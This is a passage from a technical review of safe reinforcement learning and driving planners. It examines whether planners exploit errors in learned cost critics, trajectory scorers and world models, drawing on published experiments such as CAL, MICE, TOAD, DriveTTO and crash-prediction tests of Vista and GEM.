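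Without the penalty, HalfCheetah ended 30% over its cost limit. Running faster earns more reward but incurs more cost, so the planner should push the predicted cost up to the limit. Unbiased errors would then put about half of the episodes over it. Instead, 80% went over, which suggests that the planner favored plans whose cost the model underestimated. This evidence is indirect, because Ma and colleagues don't report the predicted costs of the chosen plans. They also didn't test a constant penalty, which might have lowered the cost simply by raising the predicted cost of every plan.

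The results in a small grid world, where an exact solver replaced the sampling planner, also provide little evidence about exploitation. Without the penalty, the solver's solutions broke the limit in an average of 10.2 of 30 training rounds, compared with none in 100 trials with the adaptive penalty. However, unbiased errors alone could explain violations in a third of the rounds.

### A penalty for falling over

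Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, assume that an engineer can specify which states are unsafe, such as a robot having fallen over. The agent then only has to learn how its actions move the robot. Some states are not yet unsafe but lead to an unsafe one whatever the agent does, like that of a car too close to a pedestrian to stop. The algorithm, SMBPO, treats an unsafe state as permanent and charges a penalty *C* at every step from then on. If failure always follows within *H* steps of such a point of no return, the best policy takes only safe actions provided that

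*C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max*

where *r_max* and *r_min* are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. For rewards between 0 and 1 and *γ* = 0.99, *C* has to exceed 0.11 if failure comes within 10 steps, and 1.73 if it can take 100.

This guarantee assumes a perfect model. Thomas and colleagues prove a similar one for an agent that plans for the worst outcome in a set of predictions, as long as the set always contains the true outcome. In practice, they trained on the average prediction of an ensemble because it worked better. They suspect that planning for the worst case was too conservative and harmed exploration.

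On four simulated running tasks, Thomas and colleagues found that SMBPO matched or exceeded the rewards of several model-free methods with a fraction of their safety violations. Violations increased when they set *C*, the penalty for falling, to zero. That increase isn't evidence of exploitation, because an agent with no such penalty would probably fall more often even with a perfect model. SMBPO's predicted runs also last only 10 steps and start from states the robot has visited, which leaves the search little room to reach unfamiliar states.

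### SafeDreamer and LAMBDA

In Safety-Gymnasium's image tasks, the agent must infer hazards from camera images. LAMBDA (As et al., 2022) trains a policy inside a world model with a Lagrange multiplier, and samples several versions of the model from a Bayesian estimate. SafeDreamer has three versions. The first plans at every step with the cross-entropy method, using 500 action sequences of 15 steps and six rounds of search. The second adds a multiplier and a cost critic to account for costs beyond those 15 steps. The third trains a policy inside the world model in advance, so it makes decisions faster.

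After 2 million steps on five tasks, the third version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA at 94.3% lower cost. The two methods differ in too many ways for this to show how much of LAMBDA's cost came from exploitation. Comparisons with DreamerV3 show even less about exploitation, because that world-model agent isn't trained to avoid cost. On a simulated racetrack where agents were supposed to avoid the barriers, SafeDreamer's cost was 0.43 and DreamerV3's was 56.36.

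Changes to SafeDreamer's own model are more informative. When Huang and colleagues stopped training the model to reconstruct the camera image, the cost no longer fell. Enlarging the latent state, the compressed description from which the model makes its predictions, reduced the cost further. These changes affected the model's accuracy but not the amount of search. They show that an inaccurate model leads to higher costs, but ordinary prediction error would also have this effect, even if the planner did not exploit the model.

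The model could also overestimate cost, predicting a small cost even for a completely safe state. With a cost limit of zero, the online planner might then find no acceptable plan, so Huang and colleagues set the limit to 2.

A control planner used the exact simulator in place of a learned model, so it had no learned errors to exploit. It still struggled to stay safe among the moving obstacles of a button task, which the paper attributes to its short planning horizon and lack of a cost critic. Some of the cost incurred by planners with learned models probably has the same causes.

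### Did an inaccurate world model stop Safe SLAC?

Huang and colleagues report that Safe SLAC, which Hogewind and colleagues introduced in 2022, could not reduce cost below a certain level. They attribute this to its inaccurate world model but don't measure the inaccuracy.

According to its paper, Safe SLAC uses its world model to convert images into a latent state for the policy and the cost critic. It neither plans in the model nor trains a policy on predicted futures, so exploitation of the model is unlikely. A poor latent state could omit a hazard, but that would be an ordinary error rather than exploitation.

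The multiplier is another possible cause. Huang and colleagues cut Safe SLAC's cost limit from 25 to 2, held each action for four simulator steps instead of two, and lengthened its training sequences from 10 to 15. They left the multiplier's starting value at 0.02 and its learning rate at 0.0002. These values were chosen for a limit of 25 and may have been too low to push the cost down to 2 in the time available.

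Comparing the critic's estimates with real costs at the plateau would help show whether the critic or the multiplier was at fault. Estimates near 2 alongside a higher real cost would mean the critic underestimated the cost. If both were well above 2, the critic was accurate and the multiplier was too weak.

### Why cost critics underestimate

The optimizer's curse applies to cost critics too. If a critic's estimate for each action is the true future cost *Q* plus an error *ε* that averages zero, then

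*E[min(Q + ε)] ≤ min E[Q + ε] = min Q*

because the lowest estimate can't be higher than the estimate for the truly cheapest action. If two actions both cost 10, and each estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability, the lower estimate is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise. On average it is 9.

The error then accumulates because the critic is trained partly on its own estimates. Its training target is the real cost of one step plus *γ* times its estimate for the next, a method known as bootstrapping. If the choice of the next action adds an underestimate of *b* at each step, the total underestimate *B* settles where *B = γ(B + b)*, so *B = γb / (1 − γ)*. With *γ* = 0.99, an error of 0.1 per step grows to 9.9. This worst case assumes that the same error arises at every step and that real experience never corrects it.

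Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that errors in cost estimates do more harm than errors in reward estimates. A wrong reward estimate may not matter if the best action still ranks first, but the agent compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit. If the true cost is 30, the estimate is 24 and the limit is 25, the Lagrange multiplier *λ* falls when it should rise. This can happen even if the underestimate has nothing to do with the policy's choices.

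### An upper bound from several critics

Wu and colleagues measured how much the critic underestimates cost in SAC-Lagrangian, an off-policy method, meaning it also learns from experience gathered by earlier versions of its policy. During training on two tasks, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared its average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. They describe the underestimation as severe and found that the policy often exceeded the cost limit. They reported the size of the gap only as curves.

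The remedy was to train several critics from different starting weights and use the mean of their estimates plus *k* standard deviations. Suppose four critics estimate an action's cost at 20, 22, 24 and 30. The mean, 24, is within a limit of 25, but adding 0.5 standard deviations raises the estimate to 25.9, so the agent treats the action as over the limit. On the two tasks, *k* = 2 gave an approximate upper bound on the real cost.

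Wu and colleagues' full method, CAL, used *k* = 0.5 on most tasks. When they set *k* to 0, violations rose significantly, and on two Safety Gym button tasks the policy never settled within the limit. This is good evidence that underestimated costs cause violations, but weaker evidence of exploitation, because critics could underestimate the costs of both chosen and rejected actions.

Wu and colleagues also varied the number of training updates per step of experience between 1 and 20. With more updates, rival methods earned more reward but didn't keep to the limit any better. The extra updates trained the critics as well as the policy, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of searching harder.

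### MICE and COX-Q

Stored experience can't be the only cause of the bias. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found that CPO and PID Lagrangian consistently underestimate costs, even though both learn only from the current policy's experience. They calculated the true costs from 1,000 episodes and, like Wu and colleagues, published the gap between estimated and true costs as curves.

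The MICE method stores unsafe states the agent has visited and adds a cost to states that resemble them. For each of the ten nearest stored states, it calculates a similarity of 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001), and the added cost is the square root of the sum of these similarities. The added cost is 3.2 if all ten are at distance 0, and 0.95 if all ten are at distance 0.1. MICE then rescales this cost and gives it more weight when the critic's estimates are below the costs of recent runs, and less when they are above.

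On eight tasks with a limit of 25, Gao and colleagues found that MICE had far fewer violations than most competing methods and earned similar or better rewards. Its cost estimates also moved close to the true values. When the researchers replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, rewards fell, and the constant of 5 led to more violations than the constant of 3. Kahn and colleagues' drone had also benefited little from constant caution unless the caution was extreme. Both results suggest that the harmful errors are concentrated in certain situations, as they would have to be for a policy to exploit them.

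*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) describes COX-Q, a method in which each critic predicts a range of possible future costs. COX-Q pools the critics' predictions and drops the lowest. In navigation tasks, where costs are rare, dropping predictions can slow learning, so the researchers kept all the predictions and trained the policy on the high-cost end of the range. On five such tasks with a cost limit of 10, the critics underestimated the cost early in training and the robots exceeded the limit, but the estimates converged to the true costs as training continued.

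Li and colleagues attribute the critic's underestimation of costs to how rarely costs occur, and conclude that this underestimation is a bigger obstacle in these tasks than the way the robot explores. Their explanation doesn't require exploitation, because a critic trained on very few collisions will predict very few, whatever the policy does. To detect exploitation, researchers would have to compare the critic's error on the actions the policy chooses with its error on other actions in the same states. The bias curves from Wu, Gao, Li and their colleagues cover only the policy's own behavior.

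Li and colleagues also trained driving policies in the traffic simulator SMARTS, with a cost limit close to zero. They compared COX-Q with CAL, SAC-Lagrangian, the on-policy method CPPOPID, and TQC-ORAC, which uses the same kind of critic as COX-Q but explores differently. Each cell gives the number of collisions in 2,000 test runs, followed by the number of runs in which the car failed to finish within 60 seconds.

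| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COX-Q | 99 / 0 | 12 / 0 | 21 / 5 |
| TQC-ORAC | 97 / 887 | 18 / 12 | 28 / 86 |
| CAL | 186 / 1 | 23 / 1 | 36 / 17 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 194 / 2 | 33 / 0 | 55 / 0 |
| CPPOPID | 331 / 0 | 183 / 0 | 195 / 0 |

The two methods with pooled critics had the fewest collisions in every scenario, which is consistent with better cost estimates making driving safer. But Li and colleagues trained each method only once, and ran CAL with one update per step instead of its usual 20. Some of the overtaking collisions were also hard to avoid, because other cars in the simulator change lanes instantly and without signaling.

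### Violations with other causes

An agent with a perfect critic can still exceed the cost limit while its multiplier, *λ*, adjusts. If *λ* starts at 0, rises by 0.01 per update and has to reach 1 before the policy avoids hazards, the agent exceeds the limit for 100 updates. The multiplier can then overshoot and fall back too far. Wu and colleagues damped these swings with a penalty that grows with the square of the excess cost. When they removed the penalty but kept the cautious critics, the swings became severe and the policy was worse at staying within the limit.

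PID Lagrangian adjusts the multiplier *λ* using the cost measured in each episode instead of the critic's estimate. A critic that underestimates cost by the same amount everywhere can't keep *λ* low, because *λ* keeps rising while the measured cost is over the limit. When PID Lagrangian exceeds the limit, the cause is more likely to be a delay in adjusting *λ* or critic errors that differ between actions.

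Exploration accounts for other violations. In Car-Racing, random driving skidded on 159 steps per episode, and the limit is zero, so every agent starts out in violation. In HalfCheetah, by contrast, the model-free methods had no violations in their first 100,000 steps because they had not yet learned to run fast enough to break the speed limit. In SMARTS, TQC-ORAC had 3,215 collisions and off-road events while learning to overtake, compared with 1,665 for COX-Q. The two use the same kind of critic, so the difference probably comes from how they explore.

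### What pessimism costs

Raising cost estimates protects against underestimates from any source, but too much caution stops an agent from learning. With *κ* fixed at 10, CAP's HalfCheetah scored −36.5, below the −29.3 it would have scored by moving at random. CAP's safety proof requires a penalty so large that the planning problem may have no solution. Caution can also keep an agent away from the data that would correct its overestimates, as with overcautious off-road maps.

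Ma and colleagues adjust *κ* according to the real cost. On HalfCheetah, this produced a third more reward than a fixed *κ* of 1, with about two episodes over the limit instead of none. On Car-Racing, it produced more than three times as much reward, but the number of episodes over the limit rose from 30 to 93. The adjustment relies on violations as feedback, which is acceptable in a simulator but dangerous on a road.

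MICE raises costs only near hazards stored in its memory, leaving the agent free to explore elsewhere. It adds no protection against hazards unlike any the agent has met.

Wu and colleagues expect the excess caution to shrink during training because their method keeps the policy near one good solution, where data accumulate and the critics' estimates converge. In their experiments, the disagreement between critics fell toward zero and the cautious estimate approached the real cost. But critics that learn from the same data can also converge on a wrong estimate. Li and colleagues name a related weakness as the main limitation of COX-Q. Its critics all learn from the same pooled predictions, so their estimates may differ too little in unfamiliar situations, where disagreement is most useful as a warning.

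## Trajectory scorers in driving planners, 2019 to 2026

Many driving planners use a trajectory scorer, a network that predicts how safe and how good each candidate path is, whereas a cost critic rates single actions. The car follows the path with the highest score. Researchers can directly measure how more search affects a planner's choices by freezing the scorer, giving it more paths to choose from, and testing the chosen path against recorded traffic.

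### From cost volumes to scored paths

The first planners of this kind assigned costs to locations, as off-road cost maps do. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, describe a system first presented in 2019 that used laser scans and a detailed street map to predict a cost volume, which is a stack of overhead cost maps, one for each half second of the next three seconds. A location could therefore have a high cost while another car passed through it and a low cost afterward. The planner sampled paths that a car could physically follow, added up the costs along each, and chose the path with the lowest total.

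Zeng and colleagues trained the network with a margin, as in maximum margin planning, and made the margin larger for paths that broke a traffic rule or hit another vehicle. With the larger margin, 0.78% of the chosen paths overlapped another vehicle within three seconds, compared with 1.40% without it. With a hand-written cost function and paths sampled the same way, the rate was 2.21%. These figures cover only the chosen paths, so they don't show whether the planner favored paths that the network misjudged.

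Later systems got their costs from other sources. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) predicted which spaces other road users would occupy and used those predictions directly as the planning cost. ST-P3 combined detection, prediction and planning in one overhead grid, and *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an early example of its type. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) produced a cost map from cameras alone and used it to compare 1,000 template paths.

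In *Hydra-MDP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) scored paths directly instead of using a cost map. They grouped 700,000 recorded paths into a fixed vocabulary of up to 8,192 typical ones. For every training scene, a simulator with the true positions of all objects scored every path in the vocabulary. They then trained a network to predict those scores from camera images and laser scans, with a separate output for each part of the score, such as collisions and progress.

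A fixed vocabulary may contain no path that suits the scene. Guo and colleagues' planner, iPad, therefore generates its own proposals for each scene and trains its scorer on the simulator's scores for those proposals. (Some newer planners choose between paths with a video world model.)

### How one prediction decides the score

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced the benchmark that most of these planners use. It gives the planner sensor data from one recorded moment and takes a single path for the next four seconds. It then simulates a car following that path while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The score is

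*PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12*

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 0 if it hits a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the road and 0 if it doesn't.
- EP (ego progress) compares the car's progress with that of a rule-based planner that has perfect information.
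- TTC (time to collision) is 1 if the car always keeps a minimum time to collision and 0 otherwise.
- C (comfort) depends on acceleration and on how abruptly it changes.

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. On the benchmark's filtered scenes, human drivers score 95 and a car that keeps its speed and direction scores 22. *S2Planner* (2026) points out that the score measures one plan against a fixed future, not long-run driving among people who react.

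Because NC and DAC multiply everything else, one wrong prediction can decide which path the car drives. Suppose path A is safe and makes 90% of the possible progress, for a true score of 95.8. Path B makes full progress but hits a car, so its true score is 0. A scorer that predicts an NC of 0.99 for both paths, and finds nothing else wrong with B, gives A 94.9 and B 99. It would rank B below A only if it predicted an NC below about 0.95 for B. A path that hits a car will usually fail the TTC test too, so the scorer has to miss both failures to choose B, but no other term provides a similar check on DAC.

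Hydra-MDP's ranking rule penalizes a predicted collision less than the benchmark's formula does. The rule adds weighted logarithms of the predicted parts of the score, with typical weights of 0.1 to 1 for NC and 1 to 10 for the average in brackets. With weights of 0.5 and 5, a path with a predicted NC of 0.5 beats one with an NC of 1 if its average is 7.2% higher. Under the benchmark's formula, its average would have to be twice as high. Li and colleagues tuned the weights because the network predicted some parts better than others, and the tuning raised the score from 83.0 to 85.7. If such a planner picks a path that the scorer correctly rated as risky, the objective is at fault.

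True scores also change abruptly. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) bent recorded human paths into many variations and found that 49% of the variations scored 100 and 34% scored 0. *DriveTTO* mapped these jumps in 16 training scenes by moving the requested endpoint of a path in small steps. In a scene where the car had to stop, moving the endpoint 5 cm sideways caused a collision and changed the score from 100 to 0. The band of high-scoring endpoints there was 30 cm wide. In another scene, a 5 cm move took the car off the road.

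The jump occurs because the car's outline either touches an obstacle or doesn't. A network's output tends to change more gradually, so it is likely to overrate some paths that barely collide. A planner tends to favor those paths wherever moving closer to an obstacle also takes the car further along the road.

### Searching against a frozen scorer

A planner that only ranks its own proposals can't drive well if all of them are poor. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* introduced TOAD in June 2026 to search for better ones. TOAD starts from the planner's preferred path and runs the cross-entropy method on the car's acceleration and turning rate, usually for five rounds of 64 samples. A scorer with frozen weights rates each sample. Penalties keep the search near the original path and discourage uncomfortable driving, and the result replaces the original only if it scores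 higher.

The scorer came from DrivoR, the planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026), and had learned to score paths that DrivoR generated freely for each scene. The TOAD team also tried two scorers trained on fixed vocabularies of paths, one from the planner GTRS-A and one from *SparseDriveV2* (2026). They compared search with re-ranking, where the scorer only picks from the planner's proposals.

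The table gives results on a harder version of the benchmark, which includes synthetic scenes where the car has been shifted or turned. This version's score, EPDMS, adds two multiplying factors, for driving direction and traffic lights, and includes lane keeping and more comfort measures in its average.

| Scorer and method | iPad | Hydra-MDP | DrivoR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original planner | 34.7 | 40.9 | 54.6 |
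| GTRS-A, re-ranking | 34.5 | 40.3 | 38.2 |
| GTRS-A, search | 23.9 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| SparseDriveV2, re-ranking | 30.3 | 9.5 | 39.0 |
| SparseDriveV2, search | 34.6 | 29.6 | 40.1 |
| DrivoR, re-ranking | 45.6 | 37.3 | same as original |
| DrivoR, search | 49.8 | 49.7 | 56.3 |

The GTRS-A scorer would have passed a ranking test on the proposals of iPad or Hydra-MDP, since re-ranking them changed the scores by less than a point. But search with the same scorer lowered iPad's score by 10.8 points and Hydra-MDP's by 2.8. The SparseDriveV2 scorer doesn't fit this pattern. It already did badly at re-ranking, and search did better than re-ranking for all three planners, perhaps because the search stayed near the original path.

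The TOAD team hypothesizes that scorers trained on a fixed vocabulary never learn to rate the paths in between, but the scorers also differ in other ways. According to *DriveTTO*, the published DrivoR and TOAD results on this test set used 134,000 synthetic training examples, which may have helped DrivoR's scorer with unfamiliar paths.

Rao and colleagues provide some support for the hypothesis. Their planner proposes 64 paths and then refines them, and they trained a scorer for each stage. The first-stage scorer's choices averaged 94.42 on the initial proposals but 93.53 on the refined paths, even though refinement had raised the quality of the average candidate in a sample of 128 scenes. The second-stage scorer's choices averaged 94.72 on the refined paths and 93.86 on the initial ones.

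Even with DrivoR's scorer, too much search lowered performance. On a small validation set, iPad's score peaked after five rounds and then declined. TOAD attributes the decline to the gap between the scorer and the true score, part of which exists because the scorer doesn't model comfort across successive plans. That part of the gap would be a fault of the objective. Removing the penalty for leaving the original path lowered DrivoR's score by 4.5 points and iPad's by 4.1.

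The team also made the fixed-vocabulary scorers harmless by stopping the search when the scorer's confidence dropped and accepting a new path only if the planner's own scorer also rated it higher. With these safeguards, DrivoR scored 54.2 with the GTRS-A scorer and 54.8 with the SparseDriveV2 scorer, about the same as with no search.

### A larger pool and a worse choice

*DriveTTO*, published in November 2026, isolates the effect of adding candidates. It tests six planners on 12,146 test scenes. DrivoR's scorer first picks one of the 64 proposals that each planner rated highest, then picks again after 960 variations per scene are added. A perfect scorer could not do worse the second time, because the original proposals are still in the pool.

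The first two columns of numbers show how the score changed when the pool grew. The best available path is the one with the highest true score, which only the simulator can identify. The third column shows how much requiring a second scorer to agree improved the choice from the large pool.

| Planner | Path one scorer chose | Best available path | Gain from a second scorer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
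| DrivoR | −1.89 | +0.22 | +2.18 |
| iPad | −1.88 | +0.36 | +2.34 |
| Hydra-MDP | −1.75 | +0.49 | +1.85 |
| GTRS | −1.50 | +0.50 | +1.45 |
| RAP-DINO | −1.49 | +0.45 | +2.25 |
| ZTRS | −1.49 | +1.47 | +1.77 |

Every planner chose worse paths even though its pool of candidate paths improved. The scenes and the scorer's weights stayed the same, so this is harm from search, the second-strongest of the four kinds of evidence. The extra paths must have included some that the scorer overrated and picked over better ones it had picked before.

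The experiment changed both the number of candidate paths and how they were generated. Of the 960 added paths, 384 were random variations and 576 came from short searches guided by the DrivoR scorer's predictions. The results don't separate the harm done by a longer list from the harm done by searching for high predicted scores. The averages also don't show how the loss was spread across scenes. A drop of 1.9 points could mean that 2 scenes in 100 fell from 95 to 0, or that many scenes lost a little.

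The second scorer came from another planner, ChainFlow. Under the joint rule, a new path had to score higher than the current one on DrivoR's scorer and no lower on ChainFlow's. The planner then ranked the remaining paths by the smaller of the two predicted gains. This works much like the lowest-score planner that Filos and colleagues tested. Using ChainFlow's scorer only to veto paths proposed by DrivoR's scorer kept most of the benefit, with a gain of 1.21 to 2.03 points.

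Agreement between the scorers prevented the harm but achieved little of the possible improvement. When the joint rule was applied to both pools, adding the 960 paths changed the score by between −0.17 and +0.36 points. For ZTRS, the best available path improved by 1.47 points, but the chosen path improved by only 0.36.

### Repairs and new failures

The complete DriveTTO system starts from ChainFlow's path, looks for a better endpoint, and then adjusts the path in small steps, comparing each new version with the current one. The early stages use one scorer at a time, while the later stages require both scorers to predict an improvement. The table compares the complete system with a plain cross-entropy search that takes about as long, and with two versions that add a check against the original path. Counts of zero scores are averages over three runs.

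| Version | Average score | Zeros repaired | New zeros | Zeros left | Scenes that lost over 20 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original planner | 94.88 | 0 | 0 | 198 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy search | 95.10 | 17 | 1 | 183 | 11 |
| Full DriveTTO | 95.51 | 102 | 41 | 137 | 118 |
| With an early check | 95.39 | 52 | 16 | 163 | 52 |
| With a final check | 95.06 | 11 | 3 | 191 | 21 |

In 41 scenes, the system had a path that scored above zero but replaced it with one that caused a collision or left the road. In 102 of the 198 scenes where the original path scored zero, it replaced that path with one that scored above zero. On balance, search made dangerous choices rarer, reducing the share of scenes with a zero score from 1.63% to 1.13%.

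Comparing each version only with the current one can leave an early mistake in place. The final check therefore restores the original path unless both scorers rate the new one higher. This reduced the number of large losses from 118 to 21, and in each of those 21 scenes both scorers rated a much worse path higher in at least one run. The check also undid nine tenths of the repairs, because at least one scorer still rated the original, zero-scoring path as highly as its replacement.

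Careful search raised average scores for every planner in both studies. TOAD with DrivoR's scorer improved seven planners on the original benchmark and all six tested on the harder one. A version of DriveTTO with a single scorer improved six planners on both benchmarks. Search can therefore still help despite the scorer's errors, provided that it stays close to a reasonable path and each change is justified.

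But part of those gains came from using a better scorer. On the original benchmark, ZTRS's score rose from 87.13 to 90.56 when DrivoR's scorer re-ranked its top 64 proposals, and DriveTTO's search then added only 0.46. Across the five planners with this comparison, search added 0.19 to 0.55 points. The averages also include scenes where the score fell. In tests with three planners, TOAD lowered the score in 18% to 28% of scenes on the original benchmark, mostly because the vehicle made slightly less progress. The drop exceeded 10 points in 2% to 4% of scenes on that benchmark and in 5% to 17% on the harder one.

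Most of these results come from simulations in which other road users don't react. As in the highway tests, this may exaggerate some crashes, but it may also hide dangerous responses that a high-scoring path would provoke. HUGSIM, a simulator in which each plan changes what the car sees next, provides a partial check. TOAD raised DrivoR's HUGSIM driving score from 35.7 to 38.3, and *DriveTTO* reports an increase from 34.0 to 38.1 in its own comparison. However, HUGSIM pauses while the planner computes, whereas real traffic would keep moving. The full DriveTTO system took a median of 1.31 seconds per plan on the original benchmark.

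### Training on near misses

If scorers fail near the boundary between safe and unsafe paths, training them on more paths from that region should help. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* that good planners supply few such examples because they mostly propose safe paths. A large fixed vocabulary of paths doesn't solve the problem, because its paths fall near the boundary in a given scene only by chance.

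They therefore shifted the human driver's path in each training scene, sideways toward the edge of the road or forward toward the car ahead. Each direction gave one near miss and three violations of increasing size. The forward shifts, for example, aimed for a gap of 50 cm and overlaps of 20, 60 and 100 cm. A simulator tracked each shifted path to find the smallest displacement that reached the target, because a controller smooths out very small changes.

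They tested the scorer on two frozen planners, DiffusionDrive and MeanFuser:

| Training data for the scorer | DiffusionDrive (EPDMS) | MeanFuser (EPDMS) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planner's own proposals | 89.71 | 90.12 |
| With random extra paths | 89.72 | 90.22 |
| With near misses and violations | 90.05 | 90.41 |
| Best proposal in every scene | 95.87 | 94.33 |

The designed paths raised each planner's score by 0.3 points, closing 6% to 7% of the gap to the best available proposal. An equal number of random paths added 0.1 points or less, so the gain depended on where the examples were placed. With MeanFuser, the share of chosen paths that failed a multiplying factor fell from 3.70% to 3.35%. But failed paths are not always useful as training data. When Rao and colleagues replayed stored paths from across the whole range of scores, including zeros, the chosen path's score fell by 0.11 points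 in one comparison and the best available path's score barely changed.

The small gain may understate how much training on near misses can reduce exploitation. In Li and colleagues' tests, the scorer chose among only 20 proposals from DiffusionDrive or 8 from MeanFuser, few of which would lie just beyond a boundary. A search like TOAD's, or a pool of 1,024 paths like DriveTTO's, would give the scorer many more chances to misjudge such paths. Li and colleagues did not test the retrained scorer with either.

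## World models that fail to predict collisions, 2025 and 2026

Some driving planners judge candidate paths by the scenes a world model predicts instead of by a trajectory scorer. The scorers learned from simulated paths, many of which ended in collisions, but world models usually learn from recordings of real driving, which contain almost no collisions.

### Why a model trained on safe driving predicts safe endings

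*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, addresses survivorship bias in the recordings used to train these models. Crashes are rare on public roads, and the drivers who collect the recordings resolve most conflicts before they become crashes. When a recording includes a dangerous moment, the next few seconds nearly always show someone braking or swerving in time. A model trained to reproduce those seconds learns to predict that dangerous moments will end without a collision.

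If 1,000 clips show a car closing fast on another, and a driver brakes in time in 999 of them, a model that always predicts a safe ending is right 99.9% of the time. But a planner needs a prediction of what would happen if its own car did not brake, and the clips rarely show that. Given a path that leads straight into the car ahead, the model has to generate a video that fits both the path and the safe endings in its training data. No realistic video fits both, so the generated video shows the car leaving the path or the traffic moving in impossible ways.

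The usual training objective adds to the problem because it gives every part of the image equal weight. A pedestrian who fills 1% of the image contributes only about 1% of the error, so a model can leave the pedestrian out of its prediction and still have a low error. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom model could learn to predict the agent's death because its training data included examples from thousands of games played with random actions.

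### A test on 100 real crashes

The Wisconsin researchers tested two published world models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam recordings in which the filming car crashed. Each model received the view from the car and the path the car drove, but no information about how other road users would move, and generated a 25-frame video. The researchers started the predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact and checked by eye whether each video showed a collision.

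They also trained their own model on about 7,700 clips of routine driving and 7,900 dashcam clips, 6,194 of which showed crashes. Its training objective gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contained other road users. To measure false alarms, they ran all three models on clips in which nothing went wrong.

| World model | Crashes predicted 0.5 s before impact | False collisions, 50 dashcam clips | False collisions, 100 routine clips |
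| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vista | 9% | 2% | at most 1% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | at most 1% |
| Retrained model | 86% | 8% | at most 1% |

Half a second before impact, the outcome is almost fully determined, so the difficulty of long-range prediction can't explain the low figures for Vista and GEM.

Most often, the predicted car left the path it had been given, for example by slowing down or stopping. Another common failure was that the gap never closed, because the other vehicle kept pace with the car or the whole scene froze. These two failures accounted for nearly two thirds of the 100 scenes for both models. In the remaining failures, the other road user changed speed or direction, or faded from view. In one recording, a van crosses in front of the car and is hit. In Vista's version the van disappears, and in GEM's the car stops.

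The most common failure could be especially harmful in a planner. The planner submits a path that keeps going, but the world model returns a video in which the car brakes. If the planner measures progress from the path and safety from the video, the dangerous path scores well on both.

Part of the retrained model's advantage may come from training on crashes from the same collection as the test crashes, though from different videos. The 50 uneventful dashcam clips also came from that collection, and the model predicted a collision in only 4 of them, so it had not simply learned that such footage ends in a crash. But even a 1% false-alarm rate could be a nuisance for a planner that checks several paths every second.

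This test did not include a planner, so it shows that the error is common in two models but not whether optimization tends to select plans that trigger it.

### Choosing between two paths

The researchers then used the models to decide whether a van should continue or brake. In six trials, a person drove the van along a closed route while a pedestrian dummy on a cart crossed in front of it, sometimes from behind a parked vehicle. At ten moments in each trial, five before the crossing began and five after, Vista and the retrained model each generated one video of the van continuing and one of it braking. The researchers used a formula to score each model's two videos for safety, progress and comfort and to pick the better path. They counted a choice as correct if it matched what the driver had done.

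Before the crossing, Vista's choice was correct in every frame, and the retrained model's was correct in 90% of frames. All three of the retrained model's errors were choices to brake in the last frame before the dummy moved. Once the dummy was crossing, the retrained model chose braking in every frame, while Vista chose it in only 30%. In one of Vista's videos, the dummy stays at about the same distance however far the van drives.

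Random choice would have selected braking half the time, so Vista did worse than chance during the crossings. The selection effect would produce this result, because continuing earns more progress and only a predicted collision counts against it. However, the 30 frames come from only six crossings, and the formula compared only two paths. The experiment shows that a false-safe error can lead to the wrong choice, but not that a search favors such errors.

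Vista did better in a larger test on 200 scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark. The researchers picked scenes in which two driving policies proposed different paths and only one path succeeded. Using Vista to choose between the paths gave an average score of 63.7 out of 100, compared with 78.3 for the retrained model and 95.9 for always choosing the better path. If failed paths score close to zero, choosing at random would average about 48, so Vista's predictions were useful despite its bias.

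All these decisions were made on recordings. The retrained model takes about 23 seconds to generate one video, far too long to control a moving vehicle.

### Training a policy against an optimistic model

Training a policy inside a world model gives far more opportunity to find the model's errors than choosing between two videos does. In *AD-R1*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained driving policies using models that predict which cells of a three-dimensional grid will be occupied over the next few seconds. Models trained only on safe driving had the same fault as Vista and GEM. A model might remove a pedestrian from the vehicle's path, or turn grass into asphalt when the path crossed a lawn. Yan and colleagues call this "optimistic bias".

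Their training procedure repeats four steps:

1. The policy proposes a group of paths for a recorded scene, 64 in the case of a policy called DiffusionDrive.
2. The world model predicts the occupied space that would follow each path.
3. A formula turns each prediction into a reward, with large penalties for collisions and for leaving the road and small rewards for progress.
4. The program makes paths with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. A second term keeps the policy close to its original driving.

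In step 4, each path's weight in the update is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three safe paths each earn 2, and a fourth earns 6 for making more progress but loses 20 for hitting a pedestrian. The fourth path's correct reward is −14, so its weight is −1.73 and each safe path's weight is +0.58. If the pedestrian vanishes from the prediction, the fourth path's reward is 6, its weight becomes +1.73, and each safe path's weight becomes −0.58. The update then makes the policy more likely to choose the path that hits the pedestrian and less likely to choose the safe ones.

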